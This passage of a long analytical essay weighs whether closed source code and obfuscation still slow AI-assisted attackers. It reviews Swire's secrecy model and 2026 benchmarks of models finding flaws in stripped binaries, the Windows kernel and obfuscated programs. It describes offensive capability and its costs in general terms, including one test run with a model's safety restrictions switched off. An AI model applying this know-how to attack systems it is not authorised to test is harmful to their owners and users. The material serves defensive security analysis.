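A military base meets these conditions well. The enemy loses soldiers and equipment in each assault, so it can't make many. Soldiers caught in a trap may never report where it was, and the garrison can move the traps before the next assault. Publishing the layout would do little to improve the defences, because the base has its own chain of command for that.

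Swire thought a power grid might be similar. An attacker might need to disable several control centres in a particular order, and probing one of them would not show how the whole grid responds to a full attack. Secrecy helps here only if the attacker can't rehearse, and someone with a copy of the control software could try some of the combinations in private.

A mass-market program fails most of the conditions. In Swire's example, a designer sets traps on eleven of the twelve ways into a forbidden part of a program, so that a wrong choice permanently freezes that copy. An attacker with a single copy has a one in twelve chance. An attacker with many copies can try the routes in turn, find the open one in 6.5 tries on average, and post the answer online. If the open route were chosen at random for each copy, the posted answer would be useless and the next attacker would again have a one in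 twelve chance.

The vendor also has to tell its customers how to fix flaws, and Swire doubted that a company could tell thousands or millions of people without attackers finding out too. In a mailing-list post, *Security & Obscurity* (2004), he wrote that the number of attacks and the communication between attackers "tilt heavily toward openness" in computing. So the model that best supports using secrecy to buy time also implies that secrecy does little for most packaged software.

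The security researcher Dave Aitel (2004), replying to Swire on the same mailing list, thought even this overstated the value of secrecy. He said that "attacking" a program usually means analysing it on one's own machine, where a researcher can restore it to its original state after every failure. The attacker in Swire's example would then need only one copy. Swire answered that attackers sometimes lack steady access, such as when the program runs on someone else's system. Aitel accepted that web applications were an exception but called them one of very few. That exception matters much more for a company like Cal.com.

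### What AI changes

AI's biggest effect is on the number of attempts an attacker can make. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran its Mythos model about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD for under $20,000. The model found the 27-year-old flaw that Pumfleet cited, which lets an attacker crash a machine, and several dozen other problems. Anthropic had the source code and a private copy, so this is the worst case for a defender. On a hosted service, the operator can still limit how many requests an outsider sends.

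AI may also increase what an attacker learns from each attempt. In a typical run, Mythos read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and used the result to revise its guess. But the runs were separate and mostly covered different files, so they don't show how much attackers would gain by pooling results.

Even before AI, defenders found it hard to estimate how quickly attackers learn. Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, warned that defenders who underestimate this make bad decisions because they assume an attack will take weeks to work out. Swire agreed that it is often hard to estimate. Past experience with human attackers is now a poor guide. Expert testers told Anthropic that attacks Mythos wrote in hours would have taken them weeks.

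Security experts told Swire that knowledge of attacks often spread surprisingly slowly between attackers. Many attackers followed a script and were stuck if one step failed. A capable AI model can now work out what went wrong, or make the script unnecessary. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete working attack by morning.

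Attackers also have less need to share a discovery if each can make it independently. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper, public models. This supports the point only to a limited extent, because reproducing a published finding is easier than making a new one.

AI helps defenders most with changing their defences. Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) write in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* that language models can produce fixes and review code faster than any human team. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, notes that maintainers can now improve their code every week and regularly break attacks that depend on several flaws. But it adds that others now need much less time to work out a flaw from its fix. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos picked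 40 promising flaws from a list of 100 known ones in the Linux kernel and wrote working attacks for more than half of them.

Software can also follow the example of the moving pits only so far, because a vendor, unlike a garrison with its pits, doesn't know where its undiscovered flaws are. An update may remove a flaw by luck or leave it untouched, as OpenBSD's updates did with one flaw for 27 years.

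### Friction and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues make an argument about layered defenses that bears directly on using secrecy to buy time. Operating systems and browsers have several layers of protection, so one flaw is rarely enough for a successful attack. Some layers make an attack "tedious, rather than impossible". A model run at large scale gets through tedious work quickly, so protections that work mainly by slowing attackers down may become considerably weaker. Carlini and colleagues expect hard barriers to remain important.

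Anthropic tested whether its models could turn flaws already found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web-page code into working attacks. Opus 4.6, an earlier model, succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos, it succeeded 181 times.

The results on Linux show that layered protection can still work. Mythos scanned the kernel several thousand times and found many flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it could not turn any of them into a working remote attack. When it started with an ordinary user account on the machine, it gained full control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two to four flaws.

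Anthropic gives address randomisation as one example of a hard barrier. It places the kernel's code and data at unpredictable positions in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know what they are overwriting. This protection works only while the positions stay secret, and Mythos got round it several times by using another flaw to reveal them. Address randomisation still differs from friction, because extra effort spent on overwriting memory doesn't help until the attacker learns the positions.

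Anthropic's argument is about protections built into software, but extending it to hidden source code seems reasonable for programs that vendors ship, since stripping a binary only makes it harder to read. Keeping code only on the vendor's servers is closer to a hard barrier.

Doubts about protecting computers by making attackers work harder are much older than AI. According to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder thought this idea was familiar from physical security but applied "imperfectly" to computers. A burglar has to break into every safe separately. But Bruce Schneier's newsletter Crypto-Gram (2001) points out that once someone turns a software attack into a tool, they can give it to everyone at no cost.

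### Using the delay for repairs

Supporters of secrecy can reply that even a short delay is useful if the vendor spends it finding and fixing flaws. *Crypto-Gram* plots the danger from a flaw against time and calls the area under the curve the "window of exposure". The danger rises steeply when an attack tool appears and falls after the vendor issues a fix, though never to zero, because many people don't install the fix. Secrecy can postpone the rise. This prevents much of the danger if the vendor fixes the flaw and most customers install the fix in the meantime, but only delays it if the vendor does nothing.

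Anthropic used similar reasoning when it limited early access to Mythos, hoping that defenders could secure the most important systems before comparable models became widely available. The benefit of this policy also depends on how much defenders repair in that time. Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, after a period that may be "tumultuous", though this forecast comes from a company that sells the models. If they are right, delay is especially valuable during that early period.

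Repairs can be slow even when everyone wants them. When Anthropic reported in April, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws Mythos had found, partly because people checked each serious report before sending it on. OpenUK, which represents Britain's open-technology sector, says GitHub published 1,560 reviewed security advisories in May 2026 but received more reports and requests than it could review. A vendor with closed code can avoid the public queue, but it has to pay its own staff to do the work.

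A company that gains time through secrecy may not use it to fix its flaws. Schneier on Security's *Debating Full Disclosure* argues that software companies won't spend time and money fixing secret flaws, and GDS gives a similar warning about private repositories. This is a serious problem for the argument from delay, because secrecy also removes some of the pressure to fix them. Saif Abed's defence of the NHS closure partly addressed this problem, since he wanted a funded strategy to follow.

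The vendor also can't tell how much time secrecy will give it. *Security by Obscurity*, a response to Swire from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), observes that designers can calculate the effort needed to guess a random key but can't predict how hard it will be to guess a secret design. A vendor that relies on delay should therefore repair the most dangerous parts first rather than plan around a date.

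### Questions that divide the three views

The disagreement is about six questions of fact. The table shows roughly what someone would have to believe to hold each view.

| Question | Closing protects | Closing does little | Closing buys time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How much does an AI attacker lose without the source? | Most of its ability to find flaws | Very little | Enough to slow it down |
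| Can the attacker run the software? | Often not | Usually | Yes, after extra work |
| Can the attacker obtain it? | Rarely, if the vendor controls copies | Yes, or someone already has | Eventually |
| What can an attacker do from outside a running service? | Little without being noticed | Enough to cause serious harm | Less than with a private copy |
| Who gains more from open code? | Attackers | Defenders | Attackers, until the vendor catches up on repairs |
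| How long does the delay last? | For most of the software's useful life | Too short a time to matter | Long enough to fix the worst flaws |

The questions that matter, and their answers, will differ between products. If an attacker can't get a copy of a hosted program, AI's ability to read binaries hardly matters, and the protection depends on what the attacker can do from outside. For a desktop program that anyone can buy, the important question is how much harder an attack is without the source code, including any difficulty that obfuscation adds. For the door controller, it is whether the attacker can run the firmware.

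## How much AI loses when source code is withheld

The most direct way to measure what an attacker loses without source code would be to give an AI model the same program once with the source and once as a binary, with the same tools and time. A 2026 study came fairly close to this but covered only 20 flaws. Other studies gave models only binaries and counted what they found, or took away some of the tools and information that make a binary readable. The binary-only results improved a great deal during the year, partly because researchers gave the models better tools.

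### From planted backdoors to closed products

In February 2026, the best AI models could find a backdoor in a binary about half the time. A backdoor is code that someone puts into a program so they can get in later. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called BinaryAudit. The researchers added backdoors to four open-source network programs, including a web server and a remote-login server, then compiled the programs and stripped the symbols. An AI agent had to say whether a binary contained a backdoor and, in most tasks, which function it was in. The agents could use Ghidra and other free reverse-engineering tools. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 49% of the tasks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 44%, and Claude Opus 4.5 37%.

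Grabowski and colleagues say that a skilled reverse engineer could have spotted the backdoors in these tasks fairly easily. The models also raised false alarms in 28% of their checks on clean binaries. In one task, Opus 4.6 found the right function and recognized that it ran commands, but classified this as a normal feature of the program without checking where the commands came from. Anyone could supply them by sending the server a suitable message.

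Scores on this test then levelled off. The scoreboard on Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* covers 26 models, and the top score is still 49%, which Gemini 3.1 Pro matched. Some models did raise fewer false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 17% of clean binaries, and a version of GPT-5.2 Codex flagged none while solving 46% of the tasks. But the newest models on the scoreboard are from the GPT-5.4 generation, several steps behind the models of late 2026.

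BinaryAudit is only a rough guide to what an attacker could do. It tests whether models can find planted backdoors, not accidental mistakes, and the models may have seen the original programs' code in training because it is open source. The free tools also caused some of the difficulty. Grabowski and colleagues left out programs written in Go because Ghidra, a free tool, took 40 minutes to load one and then returned incorrect data. The commercial tool IDA Pro loaded the same program in five minutes and produced usable code.

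Anthropic reported much stronger results with its Mythos model in April. According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos could reconstruct plausible source code from a stripped, closed-source binary. Anthropic then asked the model to look for flaws using both the reconstruction and the original binary, and it found them in closed-source browsers and operating systems. Some let an attacker take down servers remotely, some gave full control of a smartphone through its firmware, and some gave an ordinary desktop user much greater privileges.

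If a model can rebuild usable source code, withholding the original only adds a step to the attacker's work. Anthropic's results show that Mythos could find serious flaws in closed products. But Anthropic didn't say how many closed programs it tried, how often Mythos succeeded or what the work cost, so the results don't show how much harder this was than finding flaws in open products. Anthropic withheld details of the flaws because the vendors had not yet fixed any of them, and published cryptographic fingerprints of two documents so that it could later prove it already had them.

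### Finding and proving flaws in Windows services

In May, Lee and colleagues published detailed figures for one type of flaw in Windows. They studied background services that have more privileges than an ordinary user but accept requests from ordinary users' programs. If two requests arrive at nearly the same moment, one may free memory that the other is still using, which an attacker can sometimes exploit. The test covered 20 components with 379 functions that outside programs could call, 64 of them vulnerable.

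Lee and colleagues built an agent called SLYP, which found all 64 vulnerable functions whether it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's standard coding agent, Codex, found 61 with GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Claude Code found 49 with Opus 4.6. In its best configuration, a conventional analysis program with no language model found 35 and raised 216 false alarms. SLYP raised two false alarms with GPT-5.4 and four with Opus 4.6.

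The perfect score is measured against a list of 64 flaws, which Lee and colleagues made by checking everything the three agents reported and adding flaws that other people had already found. The list would not include a flaw that everybody missed. The researchers also told the agents which type of mistake to look for, and counted the best of three runs on each component. An attacker who wasn't told what to look for would probably do worse.

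But across this test and some further searches, SLYP also found 39 previously unreported zero-days, which are flaws that the vendor does not yet know of or has not fixed. Thirty-one were in Windows services and eight in kernel drivers, which handle particular devices or tasks. Microsoft paid $203,000 in rewards for the work, and 23 of the flaws received entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

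The standard agents failed to produce a single proof of concept mostly because they lacked tools. Lee and colleagues gave them 40 cases to prove. When the agents could compile a test program, run it against the live service and see whether the service crashed, each succeeded in 13. With all of SLYP's tools, Codex succeeded in 22 and Claude Code in 26, almost as many as SLYP itself. None of them had the source code. An attacker with a binary may therefore gain more from being able to run it and watch it fail than from a better way of reading it.

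Strong and weak models also differ more in proving flaws than in finding them. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the six models Lee and colleagues tried in SLYP, found 42 of the 64 vulnerable functions but proved only 12.5% of the cases, while Opus 4.6 proved 67.5%.

### The same flaws with and without source

*Veritas* (Zheng, Jana and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had source code with agents that had only stripped binaries. It used 20 known flaws from ten open-source programs, all of which make a program read or write outside the memory it is supposed to use. Claude Code ran on Opus 4.6 and Codex on GPT-5.4. In two of the tests, Claude Code also had extra instructions, for reviewing source code in one and for analysing binaries in the other. Veritas is also the name of the researchers' own system.

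| Agent | What it worked from | Flaws found, out of 20 | False alarms on seven of the programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Source code | 7 | 186 |
| Claude Code with review instructions | Source code | 5 | 77 |
| Codex | Source code | 5 | 24 |
| Claude Code with binary-analysis instructions | Stripped binary | 5 | 10 |
| Veritas | Stripped binary | 18 | 0 |

Claude Code found two fewer flaws without the source than in its best result with the source. With only 20 flaws, the difference could easily be due to chance. The flaws it found also differed. Working from the binary, Claude Code found one flaw in an audio library and one in an image library where neither it nor Codex found any with the source. It missed flaws in three other programs that both agents found with the source.

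This is weak evidence that an agent loses little when it doesn't have the source. The two versions of Claude Code had different instructions and tools as well as different material to read. Zheng and colleagues also compiled the programs without optimisation, so the binaries followed the source more closely than those of a commercial product would. The programs are also open source, so a model working on the binary may have already memorised some of the code.

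The comparison is better evidence that AI can miss a flaw even when it has the source. In one program, Claude Code read the source and found the right place but dismissed the flaw, although the source contained all the information needed to recognize it. It reasoned that the program used the same number to set aside memory and to decide how much to write, so the two had to match. It overlooked that the program first multiplied the number by the size of each item, and that the result could become too large for the computer to store correctly.

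Veritas avoided this kind of mistake by using conventional program analysis to trace how outside data reached each risky operation, and by giving the language model only the relevant code. It then tested each suspected flaw by running the program. With only the binary, Veritas beat general-purpose agents that had the source code by a wide margin. But Zheng and colleagues designed Veritas for this type of flaw and did not build a version that reads source code, which might have done even better.

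### Where agents still fail

Some tests use small puzzle programs to see where agents go wrong without source code. *CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) uses "crackmes", practice programs that accept only a particular password, file or key, which the agent has to work out from the binary. David and Gervais generated 12 of these, each with no more than 54 lines of source code, and gave the agents five minutes for each. GPT-5.5 solved 11, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 and Kimi K2 solved 5.

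The models did much worse on eight crackmes that hobbyists had written. GPT-5.5 solved three, Opus 4.7 two and Kimi K2 one. These programs contained more irrelevant code and less familiar kinds of input, which makes them a little more like real software. Some agents found the part of the program that checked the password but went on exploring until their five minutes ran out. Others found a key that worked for one username without working out the general rule. A real attacker, though, could let an agent run for days.

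But more time did not help much in a test of somewhat older models. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai et al., 2026) tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles from hacking competitions and recorded how far each attempt got. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 62%. On the hard puzzles, agents usually worked out the program's structure but then got stuck on what the code was doing. The researchers reran some of the failed attempts with a larger budget or with instructions to keep trying, and only 10% to 15% succeeded. They concluded that the models lacked skill more than resources.

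Some successes were also less impressive than they looked. Benkraouda and colleagues found that models could answer some of the easier puzzles from the description alone, without opening the binary, presumably because people had published solutions online. They found little sign of this on the harder set.

An agent that can't work out what code is for would probably benefit from the original names and comments, so these failures suggest that withholding source code gave programs some protection from the models of early and mid-2026. But if the obstacle is a lack of skill, that protection will weaken as models improve, even if attackers spend no more time or money.

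### Seven models and the Windows kernel

In November, a group that included the makers of SLYP published a much more demanding test, DEEPBINARY (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*). They gave seven models 12 parts of the Windows kernel and asked for every flaw that could crash the computer. The instructions gave the file name and Windows version but no hint about where to look or what sort of mistake to expect. The parts handle files, graphics, licensing and network traffic, and the largest contains almost 35,000 functions.

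Each agent had Ghidra, the symbols for the file, a Windows computer and a tool for inspecting the running kernel. The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look up known flaws. For each of the 12 parts, a model could produce up to 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words), including its reasoning. That is several thousand pages of text. An attempt took about a day on average, and all 84 together cost about $26,000.

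A report counted only if it came with a proof of concept that crashed Windows when an ordinary user ran it under the default settings. Kim and colleagues replayed every reported crash on four fresh copies of the system. A language model then checked whether the crash matched the agent's explanation, and merged reports that a single fix would cover. This left 248 findings from 334 reports. The total counts a flaw once for each model that found it.

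| Model | Weights | Flaws found | Cost per flaw | Still in Windows nine months later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | Closed | 116 | $37 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 56 | $175 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 25 | $165 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 19 | $11 | 13 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 15 | $165 | 11 |
| GLM 5.3 | Open | 13 | $386 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | 4 | $23 | 1 |

GPT-6 Sol judged the reports and also came first, and its maker, OpenAI, supported the study with a grant. This probably did not affect the ranking much, because the replayed crashes don't depend on anyone's judgement, and people reviewed the verdicts and corrected 10 of them. Kim and colleagues also tested the judge on 30 real crashes with deliberately wrong explanations. It rejected all 30 explanations, and Claude Opus 5 gave almost the same verdicts. A bigger uncertainty is that each model tried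 each part of Windows only once, so the order of the lower-scoring models could change in a second test.

If access to AI models were restricted instead of access to software, attackers could still use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's oversight. The open-weight models tested found far fewer flaws than GPT-6 Sol, but DeepSeek's model found 19 in closed-source kernel code at a total cost of $208.

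Three of the 12 parts of the code, which read the contents of disks and disk images, accounted for 186 of the 248 findings. An attacker could reach many of these flaws only by getting somebody to open a disk image or plug in a USB drive. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each found 17 flaws in the other nine parts combined.

Kim and colleagues identified 228 flaws that were in the tested version of Windows and that Microsoft fixed between January and September 2026. The seven models together found only 58 of them. Some of the people who found the other 170 may have had the source code, but they may also have had more time, so the gap doesn't show how much the source code would have helped the models.

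In many cases, a model opened the faulty code but didn't identify the flaw. The 248 findings came from 154 functions, and the agents opened between 47% and 89% of those functions, depending on the model. GLM 5.3 opened 113 and reported flaws in 13. The weaker models could therefore reach the relevant code, much as they could in the puzzle tests, but couldn't identify what was wrong with it.

In Reveree, GPT-6 Sol benefited much more from a large budget than the older models did. It found 51 flaws with its first million tokens on each part of Windows, 22 with the second million and 43 with the third. Grok 4.7 found 18, 6 and 1. If the strongest models keep finding flaws for as long as someone pays to run them, attackers can partly make up for the difficulty of reading binaries by spending more.

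### Flaws that were still there nine months later

The tested version of Windows dated from December 2025. Kim and colleagues replayed the findings on the September 2026 version, and 110 of the 248 still caused a crash. Removing duplicates between models left 70 separate flaws. Adding the results of another 120 runs of GPT-6 Sol with different tools brought the total to 146.

Fifty-eight of the 146 flaws turned up in only one of those extra sets of runs and in none of the runs that compared the models, so more runs would probably have found more. This supports Bailey Pumfleet's complaint that a vendor can't know when to stop looking. But here the source was closed and attackers would have had only binaries, and AI could still find these flaws.

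Some of the models' findings may have come from Microsoft's updates, which reveal where flaws were fixed. Kim and colleagues compared the dates of the updates with the models' training and release dates, and found that at most 27 of the 248 findings could have come from a published fix. For GPT-6 Sol, it was at most 5 of 116.

Microsoft had fixed most of the more dangerous flaws within nine months, by September. Of the 248 findings, 64 were of a type that might let an attacker run their own code or gain greater privileges, and only 10 of those still caused a crash. Of the 146 flaws in the final total, 82 seemed able only to crash the machine and 43 might leak information. The repairs lend some support to the view that closed software gives defenders time to fix flaws, but an attacker who had run the same test in December would have had all the dangerous ones.

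Turning a crash into a working attack also takes much more work. Kim and colleagues estimated how dangerous each flaw was from the type of mistake and the way an attacker could reach it, but they did not try to take control of a machine. Even with the source, Mythos had failed to turn its Linux network flaws into a working remote attack. The DEEPBINARY totals are better read as a count of starting points for attackers. Kim and colleagues' estimate that the 248 findings are worth $661,000 has a similar limit. It adds up the maximum rewards that Microsoft offers for flaws of each type, rather than what Microsoft paid.

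### What happens without symbols or a disassembler

Kim and colleagues also measured how much GPT-6 Sol depended on being able to read the binary easily. They repeated the search of all 12 parts of Windows with different tools and a smaller budget of 2 million tokens per part. They removed the symbols in one version and the disassembler server, which connects the agent to Ghidra, in another. Without the server, the agent could not use Ghidra to decompile code, list machine instructions, search the program, or follow links between functions.

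| What GPT-6 Sol had | Runs | Average flaws found per run | Change from Ghidra with symbols | 95% interval for the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ghidra with symbols | 3 | 70 | | |
| IDA Pro with symbols | 3 | 85 | 22% more | 3% fewer to 93% more |
| Binary Ninja with symbols | 3 | 87 | 24% more | 2% fewer to 100% more |
| Ghidra without symbols | 1 | 44 | 37% fewer | 4% to 54% fewer |
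| Symbols but no disassembler server | 1 | 23 | 67% fewer | 57% to 83% fewer |

Removing the symbols seems to have hurt GPT-6 Sol's results, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The interval runs from almost no loss to a loss of more than half, and Kim and colleagues ran this test only once. When they repeated a test with the same disassembler three times, the highest and lowest results differed by at most 21% of the average, so the 37% fall is probably not just chance. All of the loss was in the parts of Windows that handle files and disks. In the other parts, GPT-6 Sol found slightly more flaws without symbols than with them, although the numbers were too small to mean much.

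Without symbols, GPT-6 Sol read fewer functions and ran more experiments, but a smaller share of them caused a crash. It seems to have made up for poorer understanding with more trial and error. Its reports were no less reliable, and 92% of those it submitted without symbols described a new and valid flaw.

Removing the disassembler server had a much more serious effect, a loss of more than half even at the most optimistic end of the interval. GPT-6 Sol found nothing in six of the 12 parts. In the other six, its first success typically came after about 650,000 tokens, compared with 160,000 when it had Ghidra. But it could still inspect the running kernel with a tool that could show machine instructions, so the test shows the effect of making code very awkward to read, not of making it impossible to read.

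An attacker with a copy of an ordinary binary would not normally face that second handicap, because Ghidra is free. GPT-6 Sol found about a fifth more flaws with the commercial products IDA Pro and Binary Ninja than with Ghidra, although both intervals just include no improvement. One likely reason is that the commercial tools recover more names. On a set of functions that all the tools could decompile, Ghidra named the data that the code was using in 2% of cases, Binary Ninja in 9% and IDA Pro in 14%.

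### How far these results apply to other closed software

Windows is easier to read than most closed-source software because Microsoft publishes symbols for it. SLYP relied on those symbols, as did the agents in most of the DEEPBINARY tests. Most commercial software comes without symbols, so the test that used Ghidra without them is a better guide to an ordinary product, though it was run only once. GPT-6 Sol still found 44 flaws in that run, 20 of which remained in Windows nine months later. Other products may also be harder to read because their makers have obfuscated them, and none of the Windows tests measured the effect of obfuscation.

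In other ways, Windows may be harder to attack than most closed software. Researchers have examined it closely for many years, and Microsoft pays people to report flaws. A booking system that a small company sells to clinics has probably had much less attention and may contain more simple mistakes. Its flaws are also likely to be of a different kind. SLYP, Veritas and DEEPBINARY all looked mainly for memory-handling mistakes, which often make a program crash. A door controller that unlocks for a patient of the wrong clinic has a serious flaw but doesn't crash. An agent without the source would have to work out what the program was supposed to do before it could recognise the problem. The comments and function names in source code would probably help more with this than with finding memory mistakes.

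None of these studies gives a reliable figure for what an attacker loses without source code, but the handicaps they measured are fairly small. GPT-6 Sol found about 1.6 times as many flaws when it had symbols, and about three times as many when it had the disassembler server. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, Claude Code's best result with source was 1.4 times its result on binaries. Huzaifa Ahmad estimated a larger gap, with open applications 5 to 10 times easier to exploit than closed ones, but he was comparing whole attacks and not only the search for flaws.

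In a made-up example from Cal.com's side of the argument, each scan of the source had a 20% chance of finding each of the 6.6 remaining flaws. If closing the source cut that chance to a third, attackers who ran 100 scans would still find nearly all the flaws, while those who could run only ten would find about 3.3 instead of 5.9. A reduction of this size therefore protects a program mainly against people who can't afford many scans, but DeepSeek's model searched all 12 parts of the Windows kernel for $208.

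## Whether obfuscation and tamper protection hold

A vendor that has to ship its program can make the binary much harder to analyse than the Windows files in those tests. Several companies sell tools for this, and software makers have long used them to stop people from copying their products or stealing their algorithms. Some sellers now also advertise the tools as a defence against AI that searches for flaws.

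### What vendors add to a binary

*AI Can Now Find Vulnerabilities in Your Binary in Minutes* (2026), by the technology company Thales, describes four protections in the company's product Sentinel. The first is obfuscation, which makes the program slower for an attacker to read. A common form cuts a function into small steps and adds code that decides after each step which one comes next. The decompiler's output is then full of jumps and hard to follow. In the booking system, the short rule about who may enter could become several pages of code that do the same thing. A stronger form, virtualisation, translates part of the program into instructions for an invented processor and ships an interpreter to run them. The attacker has to learn those instructions before reading that part of the program.

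Encryption stops an attacker who has only the stored file from simply opening it in a decompiler. Anti-debugging checks look for signs that someone is watching the program run, and interfere if they find any. They target the ability that helped agents most in Lee and colleagues' Windows tests, which was running the software and seeing it fail. Anti-tampering checks calculate fingerprints of the program's own code and react if somebody has changed it. Attackers often alter a program to test an idea, and these checks slow each experiment.

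Obfuscation and tamper protection don't remove flaws from software. Thales concedes that "if someone wants to exploit your software, they can", and says the aim is to gain time for the vendor to fix flaws.

### What the theory allows

In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues examined whether a general method could obfuscate any program so that its code reveals nothing beyond its behaviour. Under their ideal, a "virtual black box", an efficient procedure must be able to learn anything that an efficient attacker can learn from the obfuscated program, using only the original program's outputs on inputs it chooses.

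They proved that no method can achieve this for every program. Roughly, their proof uses a program that reveals a secret when it receives a working copy of itself as input. Anyone who holds the obfuscated version has such a copy, even if they can't read it, while someone who can only send inputs and read replies does not.

Few commercial programs resemble the examples in the impossibility proof. *The impossibility of obfuscation with auxiliary input or a universal simulator* (2014) calls those examples contrived and notes that the proof leaves open whether large classes of programs can be obfuscated. Some simple programs can be, and *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation* (2024) mentions point functions, which respond to only one input, much like a password check.

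Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two programs of the same size behave identically, nobody can tell which one an obfuscated version came from. *On Secure and Usable Program Obfuscation* (2017) notes that this is possible in principle for all programs, for example by replacing each with a complete table of its inputs and outputs, though the table would be impossibly large for ordinary software. Cryptographers later proposed more efficient constructions. *On Quantum Obfuscation* (2016) reports that Sahai and Waters showed indistinguishability obfuscation would have many uses.

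The guarantee covers only programs that behave identically, so it doesn't ensure that flaws stay hidden. A door controller with a flaw and a corrected version behave differently on at least one input. Even if obfuscation revealed nothing beyond a program's inputs and outputs, an attacker could still run the program privately and try inputs until something went wrong. The impossibility proof, for its part, doesn't show that anyone can read a particular commercial product in a reasonable time. Commercial protections have not been proven either secure or breakable, so their strength has to be tested by experiment.

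### Tests on protected programs

The largest independent test comes from *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The researchers wrote 19 programs from scratch so that they could not be in any model's training data. The programs average about 17,000 lines and include games, file compressors, firmware and harmless imitation malware. The researchers also built 44 protections of their own and combined them with different compiler settings to produce 262 binaries. Each binary has six tasks that require an agent to work out what the program does.

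GPT-5.6 Sol completed an average of 4.69 of the six tasks on unprotected binaries, but only 2.50 on protected binaries that were otherwise built the same way. Weaker models completed almost none of the tasks on protected binaries. Spending more did not help them. Vals AI's *ReverseEngBench* (2026), the test's public results page, shows that the most expensive attempts were mostly on protected programs that the agent never worked out.

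GPT-6 Astra kept most of its score when the software was protected. Protection raised its cost per completed task by a factor of 1.5, and that of weaker models by a factor of up to 35.3. The same protection may therefore be a serious obstacle to an attacker with an ordinary model but only a small extra cost for one with the best model. Some of GPT-6 Astra's advantage may come from the test conditions, since it ran with no budget cap and its safety restrictions switched off.

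Spence and colleagues deliberately tested understanding and left out the search for flaws. An attacker may not need to understand a whole program to find one flaw, but may also miss a flaw in code they do understand, as many agents did in the Windows kernel.

A smaller experiment gives a better idea of which protections matter. In April 2026, engineers at the software company Elastic protected one short password-checking program in 21 different ways with Tigress, an academic obfuscator. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to recover the password by reading the binary without running it. Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* reports these results, leaving out two attempts that hung:

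| Protection | Versions tested | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One technique | 6 | 4 |
| Two techniques | 6 | 3 |
| Heavier combinations | 7 | 0 |

The unprotected version took two minutes and cost 43 cents. Successful attempts cost $2.39 on average and failed ones $4.83. When the engineers raised the same techniques to their strongest settings on six protected versions that Opus had solved, Opus solved all six again, at up to 4.5 times the cost. Adding different kinds of protection therefore did more than strengthening one kind. Promon, which sells protection for mobile apps, reports the same result from its own test of ten models.

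A few dollars won't deter someone who wants to break into one particular product, but they matter more to someone scanning thousands of programs for a weak one. Elastic Security Labs thinks obfuscation still works against such automated scanning. It also found that AI makes new protections cheap to write. In the same one-week project, Opus 4.6 wrote several under the engineers' direction. One added so much work that an AI agent used nearly $10 of analysis without recovering the password from a program that ran in 55 milliseconds. But that protection relied on the agent being unable to run the program, and the engineers expected the advantage to be short-lived.

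The Japanese firm Ricerca Security tested three agents on 24 puzzles from hacking competitions (Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues, 2026, *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*). The agents could run the programs and had up to three attempts at each puzzle. Codex solved 58%, Claude Code 63% and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro 79%. Of the five puzzles that both concealed their code and made it more complicated, Codex and Claude Code solved none when they had a decompiler, and ChatGPT solved two. No more than about 5% of human competitors solved each of the four with published figures, so the protection may not be the only reason the agents failed.

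When Nishizaka and colleagues removed the decompiler, the results stayed the same on 20 of the 24 puzzles, and Claude Code did slightly better overall. GPT-6 Sol's performance had dropped much more without its disassembler server, but it was working on the Windows kernel, which is much larger than a puzzle, and the puzzle-solving agents could still list machine instructions. For a small program, a protection that only spoils the decompiler's output probably gives little security.

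Academic results on obfuscation can also be out of date by the time they appear. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) used more than two million obfuscated programs, but the models it tested included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and they worked on decompiled text instead of acting as agents. In its tests, models that reason before answering handled heavy obfuscation better than a model trained specifically on binaries, so improvements in general reasoning may weaken these protections even if nobody trains a model to attack them.

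### Agents that avoid the protection

In early 2026, a customer told the French security company Quarkslab that AI had made obfuscation obsolete, citing a model that had recovered hidden text from one of the customer's protected libraries. Quarkslab, which itself designs software protections, spent a couple of weeks testing the claim (Salim, 2026).

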